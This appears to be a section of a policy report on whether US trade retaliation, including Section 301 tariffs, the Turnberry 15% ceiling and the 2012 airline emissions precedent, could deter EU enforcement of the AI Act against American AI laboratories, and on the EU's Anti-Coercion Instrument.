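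How much a frontier laboratory would lose by leaving the EU depends on the EU's share of its revenue. Meta earned 16% of its 2024 revenue in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. Apple's finance chief put the EU's share of App Store revenue at about 7%. Comparable figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to find. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, when ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users worldwide. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that roughly a tenth to a seventh of ChatGPT's users are in the EU.

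The worked example may therefore be wrong to assume that the laboratory earns as much as a quarter of its revenue in the EU. If the share were a tenth, its annual profit there would be 400 million euros, still more than twice the cost of complying. The cap on fines would remain 600 million euros, or a year and a half of European profit, because it depends on worldwide turnover. The laboratory would stay if it could comply, but it would do better to leave if it expected the maximum fine every year.

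### The Google fine and the Section 301 threat

In July 2026, the Commission fined Google 890 million euros after finding that it had squeezed out competitors to its own services, in breach of the Digital Markets Act. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that President Trump announced a trade investigation on 24 July. According to Ingham's *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (2026), he promised to "immediately initiate a 301 investigation", said he was considering a substantial tariff and demanded that the fines on American companies be "entirely reversed". He also claimed that the EU had fined Apple 15 billion dollars. That figure probably includes the 13 billion euros in back taxes that Apple had to pay Ireland, which were not a fine.

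Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US trade representative investigate foreign practices that the government considers unfair and answer them with tariffs, other import restrictions or an agreement. The trade representative must publish a formal notice to open a case, so a post by the president isn't enough. The trade representative must also request consultations with the foreign government and take public comments, and normally has up to twelve months to decide.

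No case on the EU's digital rules appears to have formally opened by the end of November. On 22 November Politico reported that the trade representative's office was preparing cases on digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS. On 25 November, 정 (2026) still described them as under review in *美 추가 관세 발표 임박⋯韓 '15% 상한' 지켜질까*. On 28 November Townhall published a piece by a former Trump official urging the president to open the European investigation he had promised in July.

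The administration has moved faster on other subjects than on digital rules. In March the trade representative's office announced an investigation of excess manufacturing capacity in the EU and 15 other economies (USTR, 2026). In June it opened one into what Germany pays for medicines, according to Xinhua's *U.S. launches Section 301 investigation against Germany*. It could presumably have opened one into digital rules in July. The administration may have been busy rebuilding its other tariffs, or found the threat more useful than a case with a timetable and a public record.

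None of the reported targets is an AI law. Politico reported that the EU target was the Digital Markets Act. American business groups complained about Korean bills on online platforms, telecoms and delivery fees, and 18 Republican members of Congress claimed that Korean digital rules could cost the American economy 525 billion dollars over ten years. Neither complaint mentions the Korean AI Basic Act. But if a case over digital rules were already open when the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic, Washington could add the AI Act to its complaints with little extra work.

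### The 15% ceiling

Any new tariff on Europe would also have to fit with the deal Trump made with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025. He agreed to cap total American duties on most European goods at 15%. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law. According to Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the administration is now restoring much of that system under Section 301, which gives it a more durable legal basis.

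In July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 12.5% on 60 trading partners, including the EU, for doing too little about forced labour in supply chains. On 25 November it proposed a tariff for excess manufacturing capacity that would bring the total for most European goods to 15%. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) gives the example of a European product that already faces an ordinary duty of 5% and a forced-labour tariff of 5%, to which the new tariff would add the remaining 5%. The public can comment on the proposal until 5 January 2027.

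Frankl (2026) reports in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* that the Commission denied that Europe causes overcapacity but said it expected the United States to respect the tariff ceiling. If the proposal takes effect, the ceiling will be used up. A US tariff in response to the EU's digital rules would then have to replace part of another tariff or break the Turnberry deal. If the United States broke the deal, the EU could withdraw the tariff cuts it offered in return. The ceiling therefore gives Washington more to lose from a digital tariff, though it cannot prevent one.

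Washington has two ways to put pressure on the EU without openly abandoning the deal. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) notes that the November proposal includes an alternative 20% rate for the EU, to apply if the trade representative judged consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The EU and the United States had also committed in August 2025 to address unjustified barriers to digital trade, so the trade representative could cite the EU's digital rules as a broken commitment.

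The other option for the United States is to target services, because the 15% ceiling covers only goods. Section 301 also allows fees and restrictions on foreign services. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named nine service companies with European ties that it might target, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. Restricting Mistral would punish the one European laboratory that has to follow the same AI rules as OpenAI.

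The possible losses are much larger than any fine on a laboratory. The EU exported about 530 billion euros of goods to the United States in 2024. If half of them were exempt, raising tariffs on the rest by five percentage points would add about 13 billion euros a year in duties, more than twenty times the maximum fine in the worked example. American importers and their customers would pay much of that, but European exporters would also lose sales.

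An AI case might matter less to Washington than a case against Google. Google thanked the administration for its engagement after the July fine, while Anthropic has been in a dispute with the Pentagon. The chance of retaliation may depend on how well the company gets on with the president, which is unrelated to how dangerous its model is.

### Has the Commission held back?

Trump's tariff threats influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over 18 months, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The report describes divisions within the Commission over how firmly to apply the new digital rules, and quotes an unnamed official as saying that the EU avoids needless provocation in technology. Anthony Whelan, the Commission's most senior competition official, denied that geopolitical pressure deters it from opening investigations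 of American companies.

Both accounts could be true, because Whelan's denial concerns whether the Commission opens cases, and a threat can also affect when it decides them, how large the fine is and what the company has to change. In September 2025, for instance, the Commission postponed fining Google over its advertising technology after the EU's trade commissioner reportedly objected, then imposed the fine a few days later. It was 2.95 billion euros, still one of the largest fines the EU has given a technology company.

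More than a year of threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google in July 2026. But the fine was small for Google, at about 0.25% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, when the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. The Commission may have thought the breach deserved no more, or it may have wanted to limit the American reaction, and outsiders can't tell which without its internal papers.

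The same problem will arise if the Commission delays its expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. It was considering opening them in January, when the trade representative begins hearings on the 15% tariff. A delay until spring could be due to the trade talks or to the difficulty of proving a breach in a test environment in California.

Retaliation can target individuals as well as trade. In December 2025, weeks after the EU fined X, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. An AI Office official who signs a decision against an American laboratory might reasonably worry about being barred too.

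### The airline emissions dispute

The EU has already withdrawn a rule for foreign companies after its own court had upheld it. From 1 January 2012 it required every airline using a European airport to take part in its emissions trading system. Airlines had to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and received most of their allowances free. The obligation covered the whole flight, so an airline flying from San Francisco to London needed allowances for emissions over Nevada, Canada and the Atlantic. The penalty was 100 euros for each missing allowance, and the EU could ban persistent offenders from its airports.

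The main American airline association and three airlines challenged the scheme in a London court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice upheld the scheme in December 2011 in *Air Transport Association of America*, case C-366/10. It reasoned that an aircraft at a European airport is on EU territory and fully subject to EU law, so the EU could set conditions for using the airport, even if those conditions took account of emissions elsewhere. It also rejected the argument that the scheme was an illegal tax on fuel.

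Opposition continued after the judgment. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to join the EU's emissions trading system without permission, and more than 20 governments, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures. The Commission estimated the direct cost at only about 2 euros per passenger on a flight from Beijing to Frankfurt. But by March European companies stood to lose the most from the dispute. Airbus and several European airlines warned their governments that month that China was holding back aircraft orders worth about 12 billion dollars.

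The US Senate voted unanimously in September 2012 to let the transport secretary prohibit American airlines from taking part in the EU's emissions trading scheme. On 12 November, a day before the House of Representatives approved the bill, the Commission announced that it would suspend the charge for flights between Europe and other continents. It said it wanted to help negotiations at the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). President Obama signed the bill two weeks later, but the government never had to use the power. In 2016 ICAO agreed on its own scheme, under which airlines offset only the growth in their emissions above a baseline. The EU kept charging for flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines.

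The AI Act also covers some conduct abroad once a company enters the European market, so the aviation judgment would help the Commission in a court case. But the 2012 dispute shows that winning in court does not stop other governments from retaliating. Congress could pass a similar law banning AI laboratories from complying with the Act, and a laboratory would almost certainly obey it.

Opposition to the AI Act has so far been narrower, with no broad coalition like the one that met in Moscow. Most large American laboratories have signed the Code of Practice, whereas the American airlines sued. South Korea has passed a comparable AI law, and China officially accepts that its companies should obey the laws of the countries they serve.

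The EU could also suspend the airline charge without seeming to give up its goal, because ICAO was already negotiating an alternative. But no organisation is close to adopting a worldwide safety rule for AI models that could replace the AI Act. A year without AI safety tests could also allow an attack that the tests would have prevented, whereas a year of untaxed emissions adds only slightly to a problem that builds up over decades.

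The EU had a more effective sanction against airlines than it would have against AI laboratories, because it could ban aircraft from its airports. It suspended the charge anyway, mainly because other governments could punish European companies. The precedent is therefore discouraging for AI regulation.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has since adopted a law for this situation, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which has been in force since December 2023. It applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular decision. Its supporters had in mind China's blocking of Lithuanian goods in 2021, after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius under its own name, and Trump's first-term threats over France's digital tax.

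The procedure has several steps:

1. The Commission examines the measure, normally within four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to confirm this. The Council decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, normally within eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission tries to end the coercion through talks with the other country.
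4. If the talks fail, the Commission can impose countermeasures after a committee of member states has voted on them.

The countermeasures can include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment, financial markets and intellectual property rights. They must be proportionate to the harm the EU has suffered. The full procedure can take about a year, roughly as long as a Section 301 case.

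Trump's statement of July 2026 fits the definition of coercion unusually well, because he threatened a tariff and demanded that the EU reverse specific fines. A threat is enough, so the Commission wouldn't have to wait for the tariff. The November proposal would be harder to describe as coercion, since its stated purpose is to counter excess manufacturing capacity.

The EU has not used the instrument. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, and President Macron of France called on the EU to activate the instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days. Supporters can argue that possible European countermeasures helped deter him, but share prices had also fallen sharply, and NATO's secretary general had been negotiating with him.

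The EU is cautious partly because a decision requires a qualified majority. Germany and Italy, which export a great deal to the United States, could block one together with two medium-sized countries. Many governments also depend on American weapons and intelligence, especially for Ukraine, and fear that a trade dispute would spread to defence. Activating the instrument would probably provoke further tariffs before the EU had imposed any measures itself.

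In the worked example, a credible threat to use the instrument would make American retaliation less likely. The EU's strongest threats are in services, because in 2024 it bought about 148 billion euros more of them from the United States than it sold there. But Europeans need many of those services, and a general restriction on American AI would take away the models that their banks and hospitals use. Excluding American companies from public contracts, or limiting their licence income, would harm Europeans less and is a more plausible first step.
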